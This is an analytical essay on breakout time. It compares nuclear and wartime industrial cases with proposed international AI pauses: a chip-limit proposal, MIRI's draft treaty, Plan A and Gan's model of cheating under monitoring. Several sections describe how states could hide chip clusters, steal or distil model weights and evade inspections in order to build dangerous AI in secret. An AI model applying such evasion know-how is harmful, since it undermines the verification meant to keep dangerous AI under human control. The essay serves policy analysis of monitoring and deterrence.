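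This is why existing forces made the old assumption obsolete, even though China had not decided to invade. The Strategist's *Australia needs a national centre for strategic warning intelligence* says warning time has collapsed from ten years to zero. Zero is a reasonable planning figure for a cyberattack, but it is probably too low for a large invasion. In *Deterrence through denial*, Dibb and Brabin-Smith point out that countries do not lightly decide to use force and would often need to prepare. China would also have to protect long supply lines across the Pacific, even if it gained bases closer to Australia.

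When Australia gave up its assumption about warning, it did more than Britain had in 1932. The government planned to spend about A$270 billion on military capability over the following decade, up from about A$195 billion in the 2016 plan. According to the Lowy Institute essay, it was also much more explicit about the change than Britain had been. Later governments kept the new position, and the Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* traces it through official documents from 2020, 2023 and 2024.

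Adopting a new assumption did not quickly produce new forces. In 2024 Dibb and Brabin-Smith complained in The Strategist's *Why defence warning time requires urgent attention* that, as far as they knew, Australia was still doing little to adapt. Decades of expecting long warning had left it with what they called a peacetime force, small and at low readiness. They cited Richard Betts, an American scholar of surprise attack, who found that someone in the system usually raises the alarm, but leaders fail to act because they doubt the intelligence or fear, sometimes with good reason, that a military response will make war more likely.

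### From cars to bombers

Both countries' plans depended on how quickly they and the adversary could turn their civil economies to making weapons. The United States converted its economy on a very large scale after May 1940, when President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 military aircraft a year. Ukraine did something similar with drones after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

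| Year of the buildup | American military aircraft | Ukrainian drones |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6,000 (1940) | A few thousand (2022) |
| Second | 19,000 (1941) | About 300,000 (2023) |
| Third | 48,000 (1942) | About 2.2 million (2024) |
| Fourth | 86,000 (1943) | About 4 million (2025) |
| Fifth | 96,000 (1944) | More than 7 million planned (2026) |

The units are hardly comparable, since a heavy bomber carried a crew of about ten and a typical Ukrainian drone costs a few hundred dollars. The Ukrainian figures are also rough official ones that mix several types, and the last is a target. The table can still show how growth changed over time. American output rose eightfold in the first two years, doubling every eight months, and then took two more years to double again. Even the faster growth fell short of what Roosevelt requested in January 1942, which was 185,000 aircraft over two years.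 Industry delivered about 134,000.

Car makers supplied engines, parts and some complete aircraft, while established aircraft companies built most of the rest. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther had proposed using idle capacity in car plants to build 500 fighters a day, and thought production could start within six months. Car executives replied that few of their machine tools were suitable for aircraft. The experience of three companies suggests that the answer depended heavily on the product and on how much of the plant was already there:

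| Company and product | Work began | First one built | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packard, Merlin engines | September 1940 | August 1941 | 11 months |
| Ford, B-24 bombers at a new plant | April 1941 | September 1942 | 17 months |
| General Motors, Wildcat fighters in existing plants | January 1942 | August 1942 | 7 months |

General Motors had empty factories because the government was stopping car production, and it had a finished design and practical help from the aircraft company Grumman. Packard had the drawings for an engine that Rolls-Royce already made. Ford also took over an existing bomber design, but it built a huge new factory at Willow Run in Michigan and tried to make aircraft by car-industry methods, with expensive tools that were hard to alter whenever the design changed.

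Willow Run produced bombers slowly at first. Ford had built fewer than 60 by the end of 1942 and did not reach several hundred a month until the winter of 1943–44. At its peak the plant made more than 400 a month, or roughly one every working hour. Starting from an empty field, Ford needed 17 months to produce its first bomber, then more than a year of slower production while workers learned the job and suppliers caught up. An estimate based only on the peak rate would leave out that time and give two and a half months for 1,000 bombers.

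The simple breakout formula, T = (Q − S) / r, therefore needs an extra term for a converted industry. If p is the time before the first unit appears and r is the steady rate afterwards, then

T = p + (Q − S) / r.

Even this estimate is too short if output climbs slowly to r, as it did at Willow Run. Adding machines or workers raises r but does little to shorten p while the builder is waiting for a building, a design or a machine tool. The American figures for 1940 and 1941 also leave out some earlier work, because French and British orders had paid for new plant before Roosevelt's programme began. Unlike a self-expanding robot industry, none of these plants could build more plants like itself.

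### Drones from parts already on sale

Ukraine's p was much shorter. Most of the drones in its totals are small quadcopters that a pilot steers by video link, a design that came from hobby racing. Chinese companies already sold the motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers in bulk. A Ukrainian firm could start with workbenches, soldering irons and a few trained assemblers, and other firms could copy it. According to officials, output of these drones rose from about 20,000 a month early in 2024 to about 200,000 a month a year later, an increase that took less time than Ford had needed to produce its first bomber.

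Money and parts then became the main limits. In June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian firms could make more than eight million drones a year but that the country could not pay for them all. Ukraine also still depended on Chinese components, and China had begun restricting exports of some of them. A supplier's government can therefore lengthen the breakout time of a country that assembles weapons quickly by restricting exports of parts, if that country has no large stockpile or other source.

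The finish line is again hard to define for drones. Ukraine used most of its drones soon after making them, and Russian jamming made some designs obsolete within months. A stock of two million old drones might have been worth less than the ability to make 200,000 new ones a month. For weapons like these, the rate of production is a large part of the capability, and no total Q marks the point where a country has broken out.

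Ukraine's drone industry was small in 2021, and an observer who surveyed only domestic manufacturers might have expected it to take years to produce millions of drones. That survey would have missed the most important factories, which were in China and made parts for hobbyists. To estimate breakout time from latent capability, an analyst has to count civil suppliers as well as arms makers, including those abroad, and update the count as those industries grow.

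## Proposals to keep rivals a fixed time away from dangerous AI

Companies that train the strongest AI systems need chips that only a few factories make, mostly with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. These chips are easier to control than drone motors and batteries, which Ukraine's drone makers could buy from many Chinese firms. Several groups have therefore proposed controlling AI chips much as the 2015 agreement controlled Iran's uranium and centrifuges. They measure the time a rival would need to build a dangerous AI system, which would still need physical means before it had decisive capability.

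### A margin of two to three years

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, borrows most directly from the Iran agreement. It starts from the time a violator would need to build a dangerous system, whereas other plans for an AI pause start by choosing a limit, such as the strongest existing model or a maximum number of chips. It would permit AI only up to the level from which a skilled, well-funded team would take at least two to three years to reach a dangerous system. A dangerous system is one that can improve itself without human help, known as recursive self-improvement, or carry out biological attacks, for example by helping someone create a new virus.

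AI already speeds up the development of its successors, so the author expects progress to be fastest near the end and works backward from the danger. Suppose a violator needs 12 months to get from 60% to 80% of the way to a dangerous system, and six months to cover the rest. Pausing at 60% instead of 80% would then increase the breakout time from six months to 18. The model at 80% may be harmless, but a violator who starts from it could build the dangerous system before anyone notices.

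The author wants a true breakout time of at least one year, so that slow institutions can react, and admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. The author adds one or two years as a margin for error, because AI progress is much harder to predict than enrichment. If estimates are three times too long, a planned three years becomes one year, while a planned one year becomes four months. This is a good reason for a margin, but the margin covers only mistakes about T. The dispute over Iran showed that L alone might take up a year if governments relied on sanctions.

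Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by allowing each owner fewer chips. The author suggests that permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give about the same breakout time as permitting Anthropic's older Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The best guess of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, is that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to eight times. The estimate appears in a list of open questions about *Plan A*, the group's scenario for a deal between the United States and China.

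If the same proportion holds for smaller cuts, halving a violator's chips slows it by a factor of about 1.7. To make one year of progress take three, regulators would have to cut the chips to about a quarter of the original number, or to less than a seventh if the low end of the interval is right.

In September 2026, the author thought AI companies were only one to two years from full self-improvement, which is less than the target. The proposal would therefore destroy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best of these were only six to eight months behind. Starting from them would give a breakout time of about 18 to 32 months at the current pace, so destroying the leading models might not secure even two years.

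The estimate of one to two years assumes the resources of the leading companies. With a tenth of their chips, a violator would need roughly six to 12 years, and governments might not have to destroy any models. The right limit therefore depends on whether the violator is a government that openly leaves the pause with all its data centres or a secret team with a few thousand chips, but the proposal sets one target for both.

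The proposal also allows the authority running the pause to tighten its limits. If someone leaked a more efficient way to train AI, every potential violator would need less time to build dangerous AI, so the authority could order the destruction of the strongest permitted models and return to the previous generation. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, nobody could recall it, so the authority would reduce the number of chips each owner could hold.

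Iran could ship surplus uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh what remained. Verifying that an owner has destroyed a model is much harder. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a one-terabyte drive, and its owner would have a strong reason to keep a copy.

### How far the comparison with uranium holds

The author contrasts accelerating AI progress with uranium enrichment, where having half the material for a bomb does not make the other half easier to produce. This is true of quantity, but raising the level of enrichment is more like AI progress because it gets easier along the way. The last step, from 60% to 90%, takes only about 1% of the work. The 2015 agreement capped enrichment at 3.67% for much the same reason that the proposal would stop AI development well before it becomes dangerous.

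Analysts could calculate how much enrichment work Iran had left. No comparable formula exists for AI, and nobody knows whether today's best models correspond to uranium at 20% or at 60%. That uncertainty is a better reason for a wide margin than the acceleration is.

A stronger difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that progress in AI speeds up further work. Chips help their owner make better AI, which then accelerates development, whereas a bomb does not help its owner make more bombs. Iran's progress likewise increased its stock of uranium without making its centrifuges faster.

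The other contrast is that the chips already exist in very large numbers, with little monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. An AI treaty would therefore begin with a problem like the one the IAEA has faced since June 2025, when it lost track of Iran's uranium.

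Future chips would be easier to control than centrifuges. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines and makes only about 60 a year, at $200–400 million each, while most centrifuge parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. But that monopoly does not help anyone find chips already sold.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expects that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress toward it, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest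 Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft sets no target for breakout time, but its limits on training imply one. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers would need approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and no run could exceed 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* gives a lower ceiling of 10^23 for post-training, the further training of an existing model. These limits are strict compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the end of that year developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25.

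Governments would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000, into monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At that rate, a cluster just small enough to escape the rule would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Larger hidden clusters would need far less time:

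| Hidden H100-equivalents | Run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | About 400 years |
| 5,000 | 4.6 days | 15 months |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

The larger clusters might well escape detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a state with enough chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, and could link many of these clusters for a single training run. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place would be difficult, but inspectors could not completely rule it out.

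The times in the table cover only the final training run. A real project would also need data, staff and many failed experiments, and slow connections between sites would hold it back. A banned run also might not produce anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training dangerous AI would take, so they set the limits low. Even so, the rule on small clusters delays dangerous AI by years only if inspectors also find nearly all the large clusters.

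Better algorithms would shorten every time in the table by getting more capability out of each operation. The draft therefore restricts research into better AI chips, more efficient training and training spread across many sites. Inspectors would find research much harder to check than the location of a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 verification methods, including a group for identifying covert projects. Scher and colleagues mention interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

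Other parts of the draft would shorten the defenders' delays. A government would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation, and other governments could request inspections at short notice. If the violation proved real, they could demand that the violator give up hardware, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the facility. But inspections would need unanimous approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so a suspected government on the council might be able to delay its own inspection. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries also use their own intelligence services to check compliance.

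A government that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice because members may need to withdraw in time to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty, for example one that obtains enough chips to match them and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

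A longer notice period gives members more protection from a country that leaves but less from one that never joined. No notice period protects them from a member that cheats without announcing its withdrawal.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which governments handle AI as well as its six authors think is realistic. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to jointly control the supply of new chips and find the existing ones. They move almost all of them into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.

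Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring might add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new one.

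MIRI's draft would stop progress, but Plan A lets it continue under a shared ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use them to work out how to build superintelligence safely. Plan A advises against taking much longer, partly because it expects such treaties to break down eventually and partly because either side may have hidden some chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that about 1.5% of chips would be hidden, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. In this plan, breakout time provides warning and also sets a deadline, because the defenders have to finish their safety work before an undetected violator could succeed.

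The plan keeps a secret project behind by letting the legal data centres grow very quickly while restricting research into better algorithms, because a secret team can copy leaked algorithms but not chips.

### Hidden chips and lost time

The scenario's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion of *Plan A*, considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all chip smuggling to China through 2025.

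In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are doing AI research. The supplement's range is therefore about 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In the branch where a secret project exists, the project has about 500,000.

Combining these numbers with the project's rule about computing power gives a rough breakout time. Suppose that the whole research half could achieve an intelligence explosion in one year, and that a tenfold cut in computing power always has the same effect:

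| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of research computing power | Time at the best guess (6 times slower per tenfold cut) | Time across the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 62 years | 18–120 years |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 26 years | 10–44 years |
| 2.8 million | 2.8% | 16 years | 7–25 years |

The best guesses comfortably support the claim of more than a decade. But if the full research effort needed only six months, all the times in the table would halve, and a project with 2.8 million chips could finish in three and a half years. The rule may also fail for cuts much larger than tenfold, and nobody has run anything like this experiment.

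The table also assumes that the secret team has to do its own research. The team could get much further by stealing the weights of a stronger legal model, or by training its own model on the legal model's answers, a technique called distillation. In the scenario, the governments do not scale up AI until January 2030, when they are confident that they can prevent weight theft. The AI Futures Project says this date could be later without ruining the plan, but the governments must eventually agree on whether they can prevent weight theft.

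The estimate of hidden chips also does not measure how likely the United States is to notice a covert project. American agencies might have strong suspicions long before they had unambiguous evidence, and then spend months arguing about them, as critics of the Iran agreement expected. The median of 1.5 million also does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. For later detection, the supplement relies partly on future technology, such as reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that could examine secret work without revealing it. In the scenario, such measures leave both governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

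Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they still have substantial doubts. The project says most of the uncertainty about the effect of computing power comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. Unlike the uncertainty about Iran's intentions, this could be narrowed a good deal by better data from AI companies.

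Secret AI projects also become easier to hide over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that AI chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a building with the same electricity supply could hold about ten times as much computing power after five years, provided the secret project could still get new chips. Plan A's control over chip factories therefore matters as much for limiting secret projects as its search for old chips.

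*Plan A* reports a more basic objection from Tom Davidson, who compares the plan's growing stock of chips to "dry tinder". If the treaty collapsed, governments could quickly redirect all those chips to making AI more capable. The table assumes that this open breakout would take a year, while a secret project would need decades. Plan A therefore makes a sneak-out slower but an open breakout faster. The AI Futures Project accepts that limiting chips instead of algorithms might address this problem and would be easier to enforce.

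MIRI's draft has less of this problem, because it would not lead to many new data centres around the world. Its weakness is that if legal AI stands still for decades, even a slow secret project might eventually overtake it. A related danger in Gan's model of a pause is that a follower's catch-up time can shrink while the pause lasts.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Governments might try to hold rivals back without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state which tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The argument depends on rivals seeing the attempt in time to stop it, which is the condition D + L < T.

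The premise is partly sound for the largest projects. A data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide and cannot move. A government that had already prepared its attack could act within days, so L might be short. Even under Plan A's more pessimistic estimates, the chips China could hide would be a small fraction of the visible ones.

But seeing a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. The same building can be used to answer customers' questions one week and to train a stronger model the next, and the two uses may look much alike from outside. A rival could watch the site from the start of construction and still miss the moment when the AI inside started to improve itself, in which case D would be long even though nobody had hidden anything.

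Plan A and MIRI's draft both deal with this by putting inspectors and monitoring equipment inside the buildings, which requires the owner's cooperation, but sabotage has to work without it. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power, which suggests that their present means are not good enough. Until those means improve enough, a government that relied on sabotage would have to trust its spies or choose which data centres to attack by size alone.

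## A model in which warning shrinks during an AI pause

During an AI pause, a rival's breakout time could fall even if both sides kept every promise, because they would go on acquiring chips. Iran's breakout time, by contrast, fell after 2019 because Iran broke the limits it had accepted. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how fast breakout time might fall during a pause. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower might cheat by secretly resuming development. Its breakout time, T, is the time it would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Gan calls this the catch-up time.

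The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Finke assumes a lead of around seven months.

### How the follower catches up

The follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its capability each month. The follower also learns from the leader, for example by distilling the leader's models or using the leader's algorithms, and this closes a share d of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is a + dG.

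Once the leader halts, the follower's progress shrinks the gap, which leaves less to learn, so the follower slows down. Its speed falls at the rate d, from a + dG₀ when the gap has its full size G₀ to just a when the gap is gone. The time this takes is the logarithm of the ratio between the two speeds, divided by d:

T* = ln((a + dG₀) / a) / d = ln(1 + u) / d,

where u = dG₀ / a is the ratio of learning to own research at the moment of the halt.

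Suppose the gap is 30 points, the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, and learning closes 13.3% of the gap a month, or 4 points at first. The follower therefore starts by gaining 5 points a month, and at that rate the leader is six months ahead. With u = 4, the catch-up time is ln 5 / 0.133, or about 12 months.

| Months after the halt | Gap left | Follower's speed per month |
|---|---|---|
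| 0 | 30 points | 5 points |
| 3 | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months, then takes another six months to close the rest because there is little left to copy.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Gan then calculated what share of the follower's initial progress would have to come from learning to produce it: 94% for a four-month lead, about 80% for six months, and 58% for eight. Nobody has measured the true share. With a six-month lead and no learning, the formula gives a catch-up time of six months, which matches Scher and colleagues' estimate for the nearest Chinese company.

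### Why the time falls while both comply

In Gan's full model, computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. More capable AI also makes research faster.

If the follower waits a year before cheating, it faces the same gap and has the same amount to learn, but its own research is twice as fast. In the 30-point example, u drops from 4 to 2. After two years it drops to 1. The simple formula comes close to the results of the full model:

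| Months both have complied | Follower's own research | Catch-up time, simple formula | Catch-up time, Gan's full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point a month | 12.1 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 8.2 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.74 |

The square root may understate how much research speed depends on computing power. It implies that a tenfold cut in computing power makes research about three times slower, whereas the AI Futures Project's best guess was that such a cut would make research six times slower during an intelligence explosion. If research depends that heavily on chips, it also speeds up more as chips accumulate, and the catch-up time falls faster than in the table.

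A fixed deadline for detecting cheating therefore becomes too long as a pause continues. Suppose the two countries design their monitoring to reveal any cheating within a year, which is just adequate on the first day of the pause. The follower starts cheating at month 12, and inspectors find out at month 22. They have met the one-year standard, but the follower already passed the leader between months 20 and 21. The capability gap did not change until the cheating began, so watching it would not have shown that the deadline had become too long. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time or an earlier end to the pause. Finke acknowledges a similar problem with a four-month notice period for leaving a treaty, which assumes that nobody learns to build data centres faster.

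An agreement that stopped the growth of computing power would prevent this fall in catch-up time. Plan A instead lets legal data centres grow quickly, which benefits safety. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan calculates that after a one-year pause an AI company could do the postponed development at its original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Much of the rest could go to safety research.

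The growth is most dangerous if the agreement collapses, which was Tom Davidson's objection to Plan A. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, rates a collapse as a bigger risk than a covert project. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", measures agreed in advance that would make it easier to limit computing power after a collapse.

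In Gan's model, the cheater also secretly resumes its whole research programme, with all the computing power it would have had without a pause. Good inspections would largely remove this advantage, because if inspectors watched nearly all the chips, a secret team would have only a small fraction of them. In the 30-point example, a team with 1% of the follower's computing power would do its own research at a tenth of the speed. It would need about 28 months to catch up, even if it could still learn from the leader as fast as before. Gan's catch-up times therefore suit a country that can misuse its declared data centres unnoticed, but are probably too short for one that has to rely on hidden chips.

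### How much monitoring deters cheating

Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating a bad bet. In the example, each government values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half the control unless one side breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and waiting costs 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same method gives the other payoffs:

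| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If the leader learns of the cheating in time, it restarts and the two race, so the follower gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once its average payoff falls to 2.5. If p is the probability of timely detection, this happens when

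1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) = 2.5,

which gives p = 32%.

Detection is timely if it comes within the response window, w, which is the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart. Gan assumes that while a country is cheating, inspectors make m findings a month on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this to at least 32% gives the monitoring condition:

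m ≥ temptation / w.

The temptation is ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)), or 0.383. At the start, when the window is 12 months, deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. By month 24 the window is less than half as long, so deterrence requires about one finding every 15 months.

The 32% is low because it only has to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes. If a government cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Iraq took a risk of this kind when it ordered the diversion of its reactor fuel while IAEA inspectors were visiting about every six months. Holding the success rate to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month at the start, six times as many as deterrence requires. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would pay for in this example, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time.

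### When cooperation stops paying

Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.056, findings a month. This is enough to deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89, months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than accept the monitoring required.

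| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
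| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

Halving the cost of monitoring solves the problem for nearly the whole pause. At month 31.8, only 4.2 months of the pause remain, so the leader will restart on schedule before anyone who began a breakout then could catch up.

If the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the catch-up time stays the same but cooperation becomes more valuable. In Gan's simulations, a 36-month pause has a 2.3% risk of catastrophe when the follower does less safety research than the leader, and a 1.6% risk when it does as much. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the example, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

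Each month of response delay, L, the time the leader needs to restart, shortens the agreement by about four months, and a delay of more than about five months rules out cooperation from the beginning. Restarting a paused programme should be quicker than organising sanctions, because the leader already has the chips and needs nobody's help. But the leader first has to be sure that the other side cheated, which critics of the Iran agreement thought could take months. The model leaves out this delay because Gan's inspectors make only true findings, which everyone can see.

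The baseline also generously assumes that the two countries would share control equally after a race. Gan accepts that a leader with a head start would probably win more. The follower would then have less to gain from cooperating and more reason to cheat.

### Rivals that are closer together

A follower with a strong research programme of its own is harder to deter than one that relies on copying, even if both start six months behind. Copying slows as the gap closes, while research continues and benefits from every new chip. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, which seems low for a country that trains competitive models.

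If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring the follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the baseline cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin, because a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

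When two countries have equal capability, one that cheats is ahead as soon as it starts, so the catch-up time is zero. Gan therefore measures how long the cheater needs to gain a decisive lead, with the lead defined in months of full-speed progress. Suppose a 12-month lead is decisive. After a year of pausing, research capacity has doubled, and a secret programme can gain that lead in seven months. After two years, it needs less than four. If a nine-month lead is enough, cooperation ends 5.7 months into the pause, and if a six-month lead is enough, cooperation never holds.

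The leader could cheat too, but the main example assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If the leader's secret programme also gets faster as chips accumulate, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

Governments could lengthen the window by using export controls on chips to slow the follower's research, or better security to reduce what it learns. With an initial six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either the follower's research speed or its rate of learning adds only about 0.6 months. Halving the rate of learning raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

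### What the dates depend on

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and no evidence supports the values that the example gives to survival and control. Other inputs would change the result greatly. The example puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40%, but Gan's simulation of the takeoff scenario puts it at 80%. If governments believed the higher figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the follower cheating. At first, its threat to restart would be empty, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research during the pause would have made a race safe enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation would hold from then until month 10.4.

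In a version of the model where a race carries a lower risk, 28%, the leader's threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it ends at month 0.1. Racing remains a stable outcome even where an agreement is possible, so the model shows when governments could cooperate but not whether they would.

The takeoff is the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that surpasses the best human experts. One robustness test doubles its length from 18 to 36 months, and the last date for cooperation moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1. But the test keeps the initial catch-up time at 12 months, so it does not show how that date would change if the catch-up estimate were wrong.

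Plan A's pause would last five years, much longer than cooperation lasts in any of these examples. It would also begin at roughly the level where Gan's takeoff ends, whereas the pause in the main example begins at the start of that takeoff. The dates in these examples are therefore a poor guide to how long Plan A would last, but the reason they fall would still apply if computing power kept growing.

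The definition of a successful breakout matters most. Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. The follower is ahead from month 12, but the leader still reaches the top level first, at month 39.6, because once the follower is ahead it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. If success meant reaching the top level first, the follower's breakout would fail even though nobody had responded to it.

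Gan stops the clock earlier because a country might use a temporary lead before either side reaches the top. In this case the follower would have at least two years to do so. The model does not include weapons or factories, so it does not specify what the follower would do in that time. If the follower had to build weapons or factories before its lead became decisive, its breakout would take longer than the catch-up time, just as building a bomb takes longer than enriching the uranium.

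## A robot industry that builds its own factories

A country that came out ahead in Gan's model would still need weapons or factories. AI-directed robots might build them if the robots could do all the work of mining, construction and manufacturing. They could then also make more robots, and the factories and power plants those robots need. The number of machines would keep doubling, so the formula used for Iran's centrifuges, which assumes a steady rate, would not apply.

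### Three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical industry to take off after AI starts improving itself, and to grow more slowly than AI does. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model at once, but the maker of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them. Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial takeoff into three stages.

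In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it can watch them and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from bringing average workers closer to the best, a factor of three from running every firm as well as the top firms, and another factor of two from office workers moving into manual jobs. According to an online summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, the whole gain would take a few years.

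Tenfold seems too high to me, because that much output would also take far more machines and materials. The threefold gain from better-run firms is doubtful too. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between good and bad factories to things AI could plausibly provide, such as management and skills.

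In the second stage, robots replace the workers. One factory would make motors, another would make machine tools for the motor factory, and together the factories could reproduce the whole set, though no single robot would copy itself. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think a fully automated industry using today's machines would at first double in about one year, an estimate they reach in two ways.

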